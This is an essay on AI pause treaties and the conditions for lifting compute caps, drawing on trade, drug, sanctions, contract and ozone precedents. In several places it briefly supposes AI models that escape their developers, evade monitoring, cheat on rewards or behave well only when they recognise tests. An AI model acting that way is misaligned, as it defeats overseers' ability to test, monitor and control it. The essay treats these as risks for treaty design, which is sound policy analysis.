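Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system directly. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Under a treaty, that would mean a loose cap on training and a strict limit on use. The plan would be bad if the finished system could escape its developers, since the danger would then begin before launch.

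In another version, developers test the system repeatedly and launch sooner if it keeps passing. This works better than choosing a launch date in advance, which supports ending restrictions when conditions are met rather than on a fixed date. But the model assumes that riskier systems fail tests more often, and a risky system that recognises tests might still pass them.

All these results count only the interests of people now alive. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he would not argue this stance is correct. Even among them, the old, the sick and the poor have more reason than others to want an early launch. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written by supporters of a ban, objects that apparently nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure.

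*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. That is a good reason not to let developers set the standard of proof.

### Would a pause ever end?

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from too much regulation "minuscule" compared with the harm from too little. Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, since people will hardly forget about a technology if it is so valuable. Grace likens refusing a pause for fear that it might never end to being on fire and refusing to be put out in case one could never get warm again.

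The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, answers that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. The argument is mainly that rapid progress depends on huge investments, which depend on investors' confidence that progress will continue. A pause would destroy that confidence, leaving only the gradual improvement of chips. But this implies a slow restart rather than a permanent stop. If chips' performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would be about a thousand times higher after 25 years. For someone who is already 70, a delay that long may still be as bad as a permanent stop.

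In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett finds that governments and scientists either lifted earlier moratoriums quickly or made them indefinite. The recombinant DNA moratorium was lifted quickly. The indefinite ones include bans on human cloning and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere. The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and the 1963 treaty still allowed both countries to test underground.

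Grace is probably right that strong demand makes a permanent ban less likely, but substitutes can weaken demand. Californians wanted electricity throughout their fifty-year ban on new nuclear plants, and got it from other sources. If models below a cap cured many diseases and did most office work, voters might not care much about raising it. The cap would then be more likely to last, though people would also give up less by keeping it.

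### Restarting from a worse position

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries about the conditions under which development would resume after a pause. In a reply published with *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he expects a pause to damage AI companies badly without ending the pursuit of advanced AI. Governments or secretive groups might try other methods, perhaps ones that need fewer specialised chips. Today's advantages, such as several competing developers and a chip supply chain that democracies control, might not return.

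The critic answers that people would use a pause to improve the situation, and that competition between developers is not an advantage if it leads to a race. Leicht accepts part of the first point but doubts that politicians would adopt a well-designed international pause. He expects a domestic one, which would be easier to pass but would leave foreign developers free to continue. His objection is therefore much stronger against an American moratorium than against a treaty that includes China.

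Holden Karnofsky also argues in *We're not ready* that if a pause ended because governments accepted inadequate safeguards, or because people decided its supporters had "cried wolf", the race that followed could be faster and more intense than if there had been no pause.

Making restarting physically slow is one way to prevent a sudden burst. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a plan from a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and governments would phase out most or all of the existing ones. Companies would instead use chips that run approved models quickly but are of little use for training. AI companies could still earn money from those models, which partly answers wolajacy. But developers would have to wait for new chips even after everyone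 agreed to lift the restriction, so the parties couldn't quickly correct the mistake of pausing too long.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, strongly favours giving the world the option to stop. He argues that opponents who admit that survival might require restraint are in effect planning to die if it does.

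Carlsmith expects green-lighting to be harder to arrange. International inspectors might have to see a developer's algorithms before approving its next model, so the developer would have to reveal trade secrets to rivals to meet the burden of proof. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian states. Postponing green-lighting is risky too, because algorithms may improve enough for secret projects to catch up before the parties agree on how to approve new models.

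### Provisional restrictions in trade law

Trade law has a rule for restrictions that governments adopt before they have enough evidence. The World Trade Organization's sanitary agreement of 1995 covers measures against pests, diseases and unsafe food. A government normally needs scientific evidence to keep such a measure. Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure without it, and the WTO's Appellate Body set out the requirements in a 1999 case about Japan's fruit quarantine:

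1. The scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the relevant information available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs to assess the risk more objectively.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

In a 2003 case about apples, the Appellate Body held that evidence is "insufficient" only when it is too thin for an adequate risk assessment. Some scientific uncertainty always remains, and a government can't keep a provisional measure for that reason alone.

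Japan lost the 1999 case. It had required separate quarantine tests for each variety of certain fruits, and almost four years after the agreement took effect it had not properly reviewed the rule, although the missing information was fairly easy to get. The Appellate Body said a "reasonable period" depends partly on how hard the information is to get. By that standard, a reasonable period for AI alignment could last decades.

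In the *EC–Biotech* case, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the European Communities, now part of the European Union, had stopped approving genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". The panel based that finding on a separate duty to complete approval procedures, not on Article 5.7. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

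The Europeans had argued that the science was still developing and that they were preparing new rules on labelling and tracing. The panel accepted neither as a reason to leave applications undecided. A regulator with incomplete evidence still had to decide, but it could refuse a product or approve it for a limited time or with conditions.

The panel held that Article 5.7 could not justify the bans that six European countries had imposed on particular crops. It reasoned that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment, because the Communities' own scientific committees had already assessed those crops. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops in general are safe.

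An AI treaty could copy both duties. Parties that wanted to keep the cap would have to pay for research into the remaining dangers and publish the results. The Inspectorate would have to answer each request to raise the cap with a yes, a no or a limited yes within, say, 180 days. It could still refuse every time, but it would have to give reasons that others could examine.

The precedent has two weaknesses. The panel's report came more than three years after the complaint, which is a very long time in AI development. Also, American farmers grew modified crops throughout the European moratorium, so evidence kept accumulating. A worldwide cap would leave no such outside source of evidence.

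### Two defaults in drug approval

American companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. They have had to provide evidence of safety since 1938, but at first an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, an application for the sedative thalidomide. Kelsey repeatedly found it incomplete, and each time the 60 days restarted. By the time the applicant withdrew it in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Later that year Congress reversed the default, so that no new drug could go on sale without the FDA's approval.

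The default still favours the company for early tests on people, which may begin 30 days after it submits its plan unless the FDA objects. The first trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers, so a mistake harms far fewer people than it would after the drug went on sale.

A treaty could make the same distinction. Contained experiments slightly above the cap could proceed unless the Inspectorate objected within 30 days, similar to what MIRI's earlier draft allowed for medium-sized training runs. Raising the cap for everyone would require explicit approval. The comparison holds only for models that people could certainly shut down, because an escaped model could harm people who never volunteered.

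### Shifting the burden over time

If the burden of proof shifts in year five, as in the earlier comparison of dates and tests, it would be safer to change the default later. From year five, the parties that wanted to keep the cap would have to publish evidence each year that the danger remained and that waiting was still reducing it, but the cap would stay in place if the evidence was inconclusive. The default would change in year eight, for example, and inconclusive evidence would then allow only one small increase.

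The cost-of-delay rule depends on the research still making progress, and the years between would show whether it was. If supporters had nothing new to report for three years, others could reasonably ask what further waiting would achieve.

The parties should require more evidence before they change the default. Running 20,000 trials instead of 5,000 reduces the chance that the cap rises for models twice as dangerous as the limit allows from 46% to about 3%. If models behave better because they recognise the tests, extra trials won't help and the default should not change.

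### Paying for the evidence

A state with no AI laboratory could not run 20,000 trials or check somebody else's. If it wanted the cap raised to get better medicines sooner, it would depend on foreign companies to make the case. If it feared the stronger models, it would lose the argument once the burden of proof shifted to those who wanted to keep the cap, even if it was right.

Other fields have partly solved this problem by sharing assessments. The World Health Organization evaluates medicines and vaccines through its prequalification programme, and countries with weaker regulators can rely on the results. In the United States, drug companies pay much of the cost of review. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a typical application that includes clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

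An AI treaty could fund a shared laboratory with a levy on large training runs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's peak speed, so a 1% levy would raise about $14 million. The developers who pay the levy should not choose the evaluators. Poorer states should be able to appoint some of the staff and order their own tests. If the laboratory investigated only rich countries' questions, poorer states would still have the same burden of proof and no way to meet it.

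## How do parties that gain from delay change the conditions?

Rules of proof help only if nobody changes the test midway. A state that leads when a compute cap takes effect may want to prolong the cap because it preserves that lead. A leading company more often wants the cap lifted early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The state and the company both have reason to control the definitions, and they will push for opposite changes.

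The invented clause raises the cap if models evade their monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, but it doesn't define "evade". Suppose that in 5,000 trials a model tries to evade monitoring twelve times and succeeds twice. Counting every attempt gives a rate of 1 in 417, which keeps the cap where it is, while counting only successes gives 1 in 2,500, which allows the cap to rise.

A party's interest in delay can change. A trailing state may come to favor a cap that lets it catch up, and a company with the best permitted model may favor one that stops rivals from passing it. This is a reason to settle definitions at the start, while governments are still unsure whether they will gain from delay.

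### Five methods

A party can reinterpret a term without changing the text. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test space-based defences that used new technologies such as lasers. For thirteen years, American governments had read the treaty as forbidding this. Many senators objected, and the Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993.

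Adding a new condition after the first is met works best as a delaying tactic when lifting the restriction requires a vote. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a 1974 American law, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. In 1994 President Clinton found that Russia fully complied. Congress kept the law in force for Russia until 2012, while its members raised other complaints, including Russian barriers to American poultry. Congress then tied the repeal to sanctions on Russian officials for human rights abuses. The delay did little economic harm, because Russia had provisional normal trade terms throughout.

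Parties that replace a measure often have a good reason. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had outgrown the company's tests of research ability by early 2026, so its February judgement that they could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. If all 16 had said no, and they were a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed. METR's original review (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion, but because of other evidence. The old tests did need replacing, but it is a problem that Anthropic, the company under examination, chose the replacement.

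Withholding evidence can help either side. A government that wants to keep the cap can deny inspectors access to its strongest models, so that they never complete the second round of tests. A developer that wants a higher cap can hide its failures. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA against what drug companies had published. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive.

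A party can also stop the deciding body from sitting. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, and membership fell below three in December 2019. A government that lost a dispute could then appeal, and the ruling would not take effect while the appeal waited to be heard. American officials had real complaints, including that the body exceeded its mandate, but blocking appointments let them halt its work without having to persuade other governments.

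### Sanctions on Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, the Council passed Resolution 687, which set separate conditions for lifting the bans on Iraqi exports and imports. The ban on exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and material for nuclear weapons, all under inspection. The Council would review the ban on imports every 60 days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices", a phrase that could cover almost anything.

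In May 1991 Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, said the sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone, and President Bush took much the same position two weeks later. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The United States could keep the export ban in place without amending the resolution, because ending the ban required the Council's agreement, which an American veto could prevent.

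This weakened Iraq's reason to comply. Full disclosure would expose years of lies and, in Saddam's eyes, show Iran that Iraq was weak. Suppose ending sanctions was worth five times as much to him as avoiding disclosure. Disclosure would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of relief by more than 20 percentage points. A promised veto pushes that increase towards zero, and only giving up power would have satisfied Washington.

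Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, much of it secretly and without reliable records, and hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Saddam's main goal had been to escape sanctions, and that he had also wanted Iran to be unsure whether Iraq still had banned weapons. So the pressure produced a good deal of disarmament despite the American statements. Iraq had some hope of relief because France and Russia favoured it, and it also feared attack.

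The statements probably did the most damage to Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. In October 1998 the Council offered a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance, but the United States would not commit to ending the oil embargo if the review went well. Iraq stopped working with the inspectors the next day, the same day Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to support removing Saddam's government.

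American officials could answer that Iraq never met the original condition, and that a government caught hiding a weapons programme deserved no benefit of the doubt. That is a fair defence of keeping the sanctions in 1995, but it doesn't explain the statements of May 1991, when inspectors had barely started work. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after the invasion had removed Saddam.

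### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that would end its rights to later technology once OpenAI reached "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Microsoft therefore gained from a later finding that OpenAI had reached AGI, while OpenAI gained from an earlier one.

| Version | Meaning of AGI | Judge | What depended on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
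| From 2019 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023 terms, as The Information reported them | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board | The same rights |
| October 2025 | No published test | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and some rights to its research |
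| April 2026 | No longer relevant to the payments | None needed | Payments run to 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |

The first definition left the decision to the company that would profit from it. "Most economically valuable work" has no agreed list of tasks, and the board could have read it generously. The profit figure was far easier to check, but it did not measure how general a system was. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that was not very general, or build a very general system and earn little because competitors had one too.

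The 2025 version improved the choice of judge more than the definition of AGI. The companies announced a panel but did not publish its members or the test it would apply. They also began to replace the AGI condition with dates. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. The 2026 version finished replacing the payments' AGI condition with dates.

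Both companies agreed to every change, so none of this required bad faith. Even with excellent lawyers, they apparently found it easier to put a price on the uncertainty than to define AGI. They could do that because they were mostly dividing money. Two governments could also trade a hard condition for a date, but the resulting risk would also fall on billions of people who had no part in the bargain.

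### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Unlike a lift condition, Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research adds duties when it is met. A company that wanted to avoid those duties would therefore gain by treating the threshold as unmet.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and a further speed-up likely. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" that doubling. The company compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it made without such help.

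The measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose capability rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI helped much, and rises by 19 now. Measured against that average, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the baseline is instead the fastest extended stretch of those earlier years, when capability rose by 12 points a year, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast.

The risk report Anthropic published in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below 2 and added that a higher figure seemed plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that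 the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

The public wording was true of the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. If estimates like this have a standard error of 0.3 (a figure invented for illustration), a reading of 1.97 leaves a 46% chance that the true factor exceeds 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so it would have put that chance lower. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also lean towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

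Estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added unreleased models. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its team. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

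Anthropic revised its position in a share prospectus. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. On 10 November it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

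Acting on expectations makes sense for a warning, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, and a company that waits for them will add its safeguards late. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not reveal which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The same wording would be dangerous in a condition for lifting restrictions, because a government could raise a cap just because it expected models to be safe.

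Anthropic also controlled what the public could see of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason and arguably a safety one too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic has not always used such powers. It could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published for METR in October, but it removed nothing.

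The consequences of reaching the threshold may matter more than its wording. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now plans fuller records of AI development, more security research and systematic alignment assessments, and it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry that it will not promise to follow alone. A company that no longer has to pause has less reason to deny that it has reached the threshold. Drafters who worry about changes to a condition should therefore also guard against changes to its consequences.

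### Telling bad faith from honest revision

Some revisions are necessary, and parties would be stuck with bad tests if a treaty counted every change as cheating. Motives are hard to prove, but other parties can look at when a change is proposed, whom it hurts and what would satisfy the revised condition.

A change proposed before the results are known deserves more trust than one proposed afterwards. Timing isn't conclusive, though, because people often discover that a measure is flawed from a bad result. A party reveals more about its motives when it announces a new demand before there is any evidence to respond to, as American officials did over Iraq in May 1991.

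It also counts in a party's favour if the revision goes against its interest. Anthropic's November decision partly did, since it added duties and contradicted the impression the August report had left. But the new duties were fairly mild, and companies that sell shares can face lawsuits for leaving out important risks. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, so the company had strong legal reasons to be frank. On the available evidence, the decision looks like an honest revision that outsiders can't properly check.

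A longer record of revisions makes it easier to judge whether they are honest. If honest revisions favour their proposer half the time, the chance that eight in a row do so is 1 in 256. Half is probably too low, because even honest people look harder for flaws in tests they are failing. If the rate is three quarters, the chance is about 1 in 10, so eight in a row would justify suspicion but wouldn't settle whether the revisions were honest.

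Finally, the proposer should be able to describe evidence that would satisfy the new condition and that the other side could realistically produce. "Saddam must go" was clear, but no government can be expected to give up power to meet a condition. American officials may have sincerely believed that Saddam would rearm once the sanctions ended. If so, they could have openly asked the Council to adopt a new condition, and the other members and Iraq would have known what was required to lift the sanctions.

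### Drafting remedies

A treaty can make most of these methods harder to use, at some cost when the science changes.

| Remedy | Method it obstructs | Cost when the science changes |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions fixed at signature | Reinterpreting terms, replacing measures | Tests become too easy or miss new kinds of failure |
| A closed list of conditions | Adding conditions | A newly discovered danger cannot stop an increase |
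| Written reasons for refusal | Shifting objections | Officials may defend an old reason after it stops making sense |
| Deadlines for decisions | Never convening the body | The body may have to rule before it understands new results |
| Guaranteed access to evidence | Withholding data | A fixed list of documents goes out of date, and broader access exposes more trade secrets |

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to update definitions without reopening a whole treaty. A single negative vote can defeat an amendment to its main duties, but its lists of chemicals are easier to change. If the convention's executive council recommends a change, the change stands unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party does object, the matter goes to a conference of the parties, which can decide it by a two-thirds vote. In November 2019 the parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the most tightly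 controlled list, about 21 months after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

An AI treaty could keep its definitions and tests in a similar annex and add a rule that changes apply only from the next round of tests. Nobody could then reverse an existing result by changing the definitions or tests. However, inspectors may have to finish a round with a test they know to be flawed. If the flaw makes dangerous models look safe, the Inspectorate should be able to suspend a favourable result for, say, 90 days while the parties vote on a correction.

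A closed list similarly needs a way to admit new conditions. The parties could add a condition by the same majority that lifts the cap, and the addition could lapse after two years unless they renewed it. That would let them respond to a real discovery without making a condition added in one bad year permanent. But a blocking minority could keep a sound condition off the list. Governments that fear this will want a smaller majority for additions, though their rivals could use it too.

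The easiest remedy is to require written reasons for each refusal. The agency should state what result would have led to approval, so that others can compare this with its next refusal. An agency may write vaguely, particularly if it expects the science to change and doesn't want to be held to its earlier statements. Requiring it to name at least one measurable shortfall would limit this, though some real dangers can't yet be measured.

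A deadline does little if the cap stays in place when the Council misses it. A missed deadline could instead pass the decision to a standing panel chosen when the agreement is signed, for example if the Council has not met within 90 days. Panel members would need to serve until their successors took office, because otherwise a government could disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. When new results are confusing, the panel should be able to extend the deadline once, if it gives reasons.

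A treaty should specify the questions that inspectors may investigate instead of the documents they may read. METR relied partly on the dates when unreleased models became available to most Anthropic employees, which a drafter could easily have left off a list of documents a few years ago. Some secrecy will remain, since companies will be especially reluctant to show their training methods to a rival's inspectors. When a party withholds evidence, courts often assume that the evidence would have hurt that party. An AI treaty could do the same, so that a developer seeking a higher cap would not benefit from hiding failures and a government defending the cap would not benefit from keeping inspectors out. This rule would sometimes penalise a party with an honest reason for secrecy, but that party could avoid the penalty by letting a neutral evaluator see the material.

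None of these remedies would have bound the United States over Iraq, because lifting the ban on Iraqi exports required a Security Council vote, which the United States could veto for any reason. The Council could have written Resolution 687 to end the ban without another vote once inspectors reported that Iraq had disarmed, as it later arranged for Iran. Even then, inspectors might never have sent that report, because years of records were missing.

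## Can a condition be written before the science exists?

Fixing the definitions at signing stops a party from reinterpreting them later, but drafters can define only what they already understand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) used a cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems. The robot should not break things on the way to its goal, cheat on its reward, need constant supervision, explore dangerously or fail in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose that states had capped AI development that year and agreed to lift the cap once researchers had solved all five. The list was sensible, and people still work on it, but it did not include the problem that a model might recognise a test and behave well only during it, which is now a main reason to doubt test results. Someone could stretch "unfamiliar surroundings" to cover this problem, but probably only with hindsight.

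If those states had instead agreed to lift the cap when AI was "safe", the condition would still apply today, but the most powerful parties could decide what it meant. A vague condition written now would have the same problem, but a precise one may test the wrong thing.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers know this as the choice between a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, and a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules typically take more effort to write but less to use, because under a standard people have to work out what is required and a judge has to settle each case.

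On cost alone, a lift condition should probably be an open standard rather than a numerical rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a numerical alignment test costs $500 million to develop and $10 million each time it is applied. An open standard costs $20 million to negotiate and $100 million each time, because experts must argue every case from the beginning. The test becomes cheaper in total only at the sixth use. The parties might use a lift condition three or four times, and might have to replace the test in between.

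Predictability is a reason to prefer a rule. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what it requires. A developer who knows the test can prepare for it years ahead, while one who knows only that models must be "safe" may do the wrong safety work, or spend the money lobbying the people who decide whether models are safe.

But Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is, since a rule can be crude and a standard can become detailed. This eases the dilemma a little, because a treaty can be vague at signing and still give developers a rule, as long as somebody fills in the content before developers train the models it covers.

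### Incomplete contracts

Starting in 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of what happens when a contract is incomplete, meaning that it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation. A contract can be incomplete because the parties didn't foresee a situation, or because they can both recognise it but can't prove it to a court. For example, American and Chinese scientists might privately agree that a model was safe but have no evidence that would oblige either government to act.

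Somebody then decides whatever the contract leaves open. In business this is usually the owner of the asset. Under an AI treaty it would be whichever party the default favours, and that party can demand concessions in return for its consent. Suppose a Chinese developer could spend $10 billion on safety research that would justify a higher cap, worth $16 billion to China. If raising the cap takes an American vote, Washington could demand concessions worth $8 billion. The remaining $8 billion would be less than the cost of the research, so China wouldn't fund it. The cap would then stay for lack of research that was possible and worth doing.

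The theory's usual remedy is to give control to the party whose investment matters most. Here that would mean letting developers decide whether their own safety research had succeeded. The theory covers only gains and losses to the parties, but a bad decision about superintelligence would also harm everyone else.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties don't have to foresee every situation if they can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them. They can agree on a procedure now and describe the situation when it arrives. However, the result is much weaker if the parties can renegotiate afterwards, which governments always can.

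### Procedures, partial tests and problem lists

Drafters could specify a procedure instead of a result. For domestic regulation, Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal for a company to take on a meaningful risk of killing everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that the company meets clear safety standards. He thinks the company's safety case should be at least as detailed as those in nuclear power or commercial flight. Legislators could name the certifier, its powers and its deadlines today, and those provisions would still apply if the science changed. But the safety standards don't exist yet, and without them a certifier could follow the procedure correctly and still approve a dangerous model. Carlsmith also points out that no international body can set and enforce rules the way a national government does.

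Another approach is to write necessary conditions now and sufficient ones later. This suits current alignment science, in which tests can reveal a bad model but can't establish that a model is good. Finke encourages AI companies to start from the conditions they already require before releasing a model and develop them into sufficient ones. Until the sufficient conditions are written, a developer whose models have passed every test will say that it has earned a higher cap, and its opponents will answer that the list was never meant to be complete. Adding tests doesn't settle this dispute, and it blocks more safe models by mistake. If 90% of safe models pass each of five independent tests, only 59% pass all five.

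A list of research problems, like the one Finke imagines for an expert council, would show scientists in every country what to work on. It could also borrow a safeguard from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution to a Millennium Prize problem is published to see whether mathematicians accept it. But the 2016 list shows how quickly the most worrying problem can change. Loose wording is also a danger. Mathematicians still disagree about whether some of the 23 problems David Hilbert set out in 1900 count as solved, because he didn't say exactly what a solution would be.

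The remaining option is to let a new body write the condition by a deadline. States have done something similar for the ozone layer.

### How the ozone treaties deferred their limits

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research but accepted no binding limits on emissions. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole.

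HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's edition of the original text, sets out a schedule for five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to hold consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by half from July 1998. The last cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

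The 1987 Montreal Protocol fixed a formula but left some of its numbers open. Each country multiplied the amount of each chemical by its "ozone-depleting potential" and added up the results, and the parties could revise the potentials as the science improved. The 1987 text listed the potential of halon-2402, a fire-fighting chemical, as "to be determined". The parties later set it at 6, six times that of a common CFC.

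They also scheduled reassessments of the limits for 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels, which had a year to report. The parties could then adjust the limits by a two-thirds vote if that majority accounted for at least half of consumption. An adjustment bound every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice.

The parties first used this power in London on 29 June 1990, and the changes took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). By 2018 the parties had made seven rounds of adjustments. The adjusted schedule in the consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required developed countries to end nearly all CFC consumption from 1996, more than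 two years before the original schedule would have required them to halve it.

Adding chemicals was harder than changing the limits on those already covered, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties needed amendments to limit hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which industry had adopted as safer substitutes but which turned out to damage ozone too, though less. The parties also changed who could block an adjustment. The 1987 rule gave extra weight to countries that consumed large amounts of the controlled chemicals. The London amendment, as published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, instead required separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries.

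The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for filling in a treaty's numbers after signing, but it is a weaker precedent for lifting restrictions. Scientists could measure ozone with instruments, so the treaty's assessment panels had something definite to report. The parties also used adjustments mainly to tighten the limits. If they tightened too much, companies paid for substitutes sooner than necessary, and the parties could still exempt essential uses such as asthma inhalers. An AI body would be deciding how far to loosen limits, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

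### Finke's two stages

Finke takes the ozone treaties as a model but reverses their order. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so governments could spend two years on research before accepting limits. AI development is fast and exponential, so he would impose the restrictions at once and defer the conditions for relaxing them. Waiting would also let the parties see how the restrictions affected safety research before they wrote the conditions.

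His full recommendation, which assumes a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO, is as follows:

- The agreement ends after five years.
- During that time the parties set up an organisation that proposes the conditions for relaxation and will determine whether they are satisfied.
- The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society.
- The parties themselves must agree to the conditions. If they can't do so within five years, they may agree to a two-year extension or terminate the agreement.
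- A state may withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because an organisation acting alone might make them too lax or too strict. He includes the withdrawal clause mainly in case a state outside the agreement comes close to building frontier AI, and would leave it out if no such state existed. The four-month notice period is fairly short and would fall at the 28th percentile in a study he cites of 86 international agreements.

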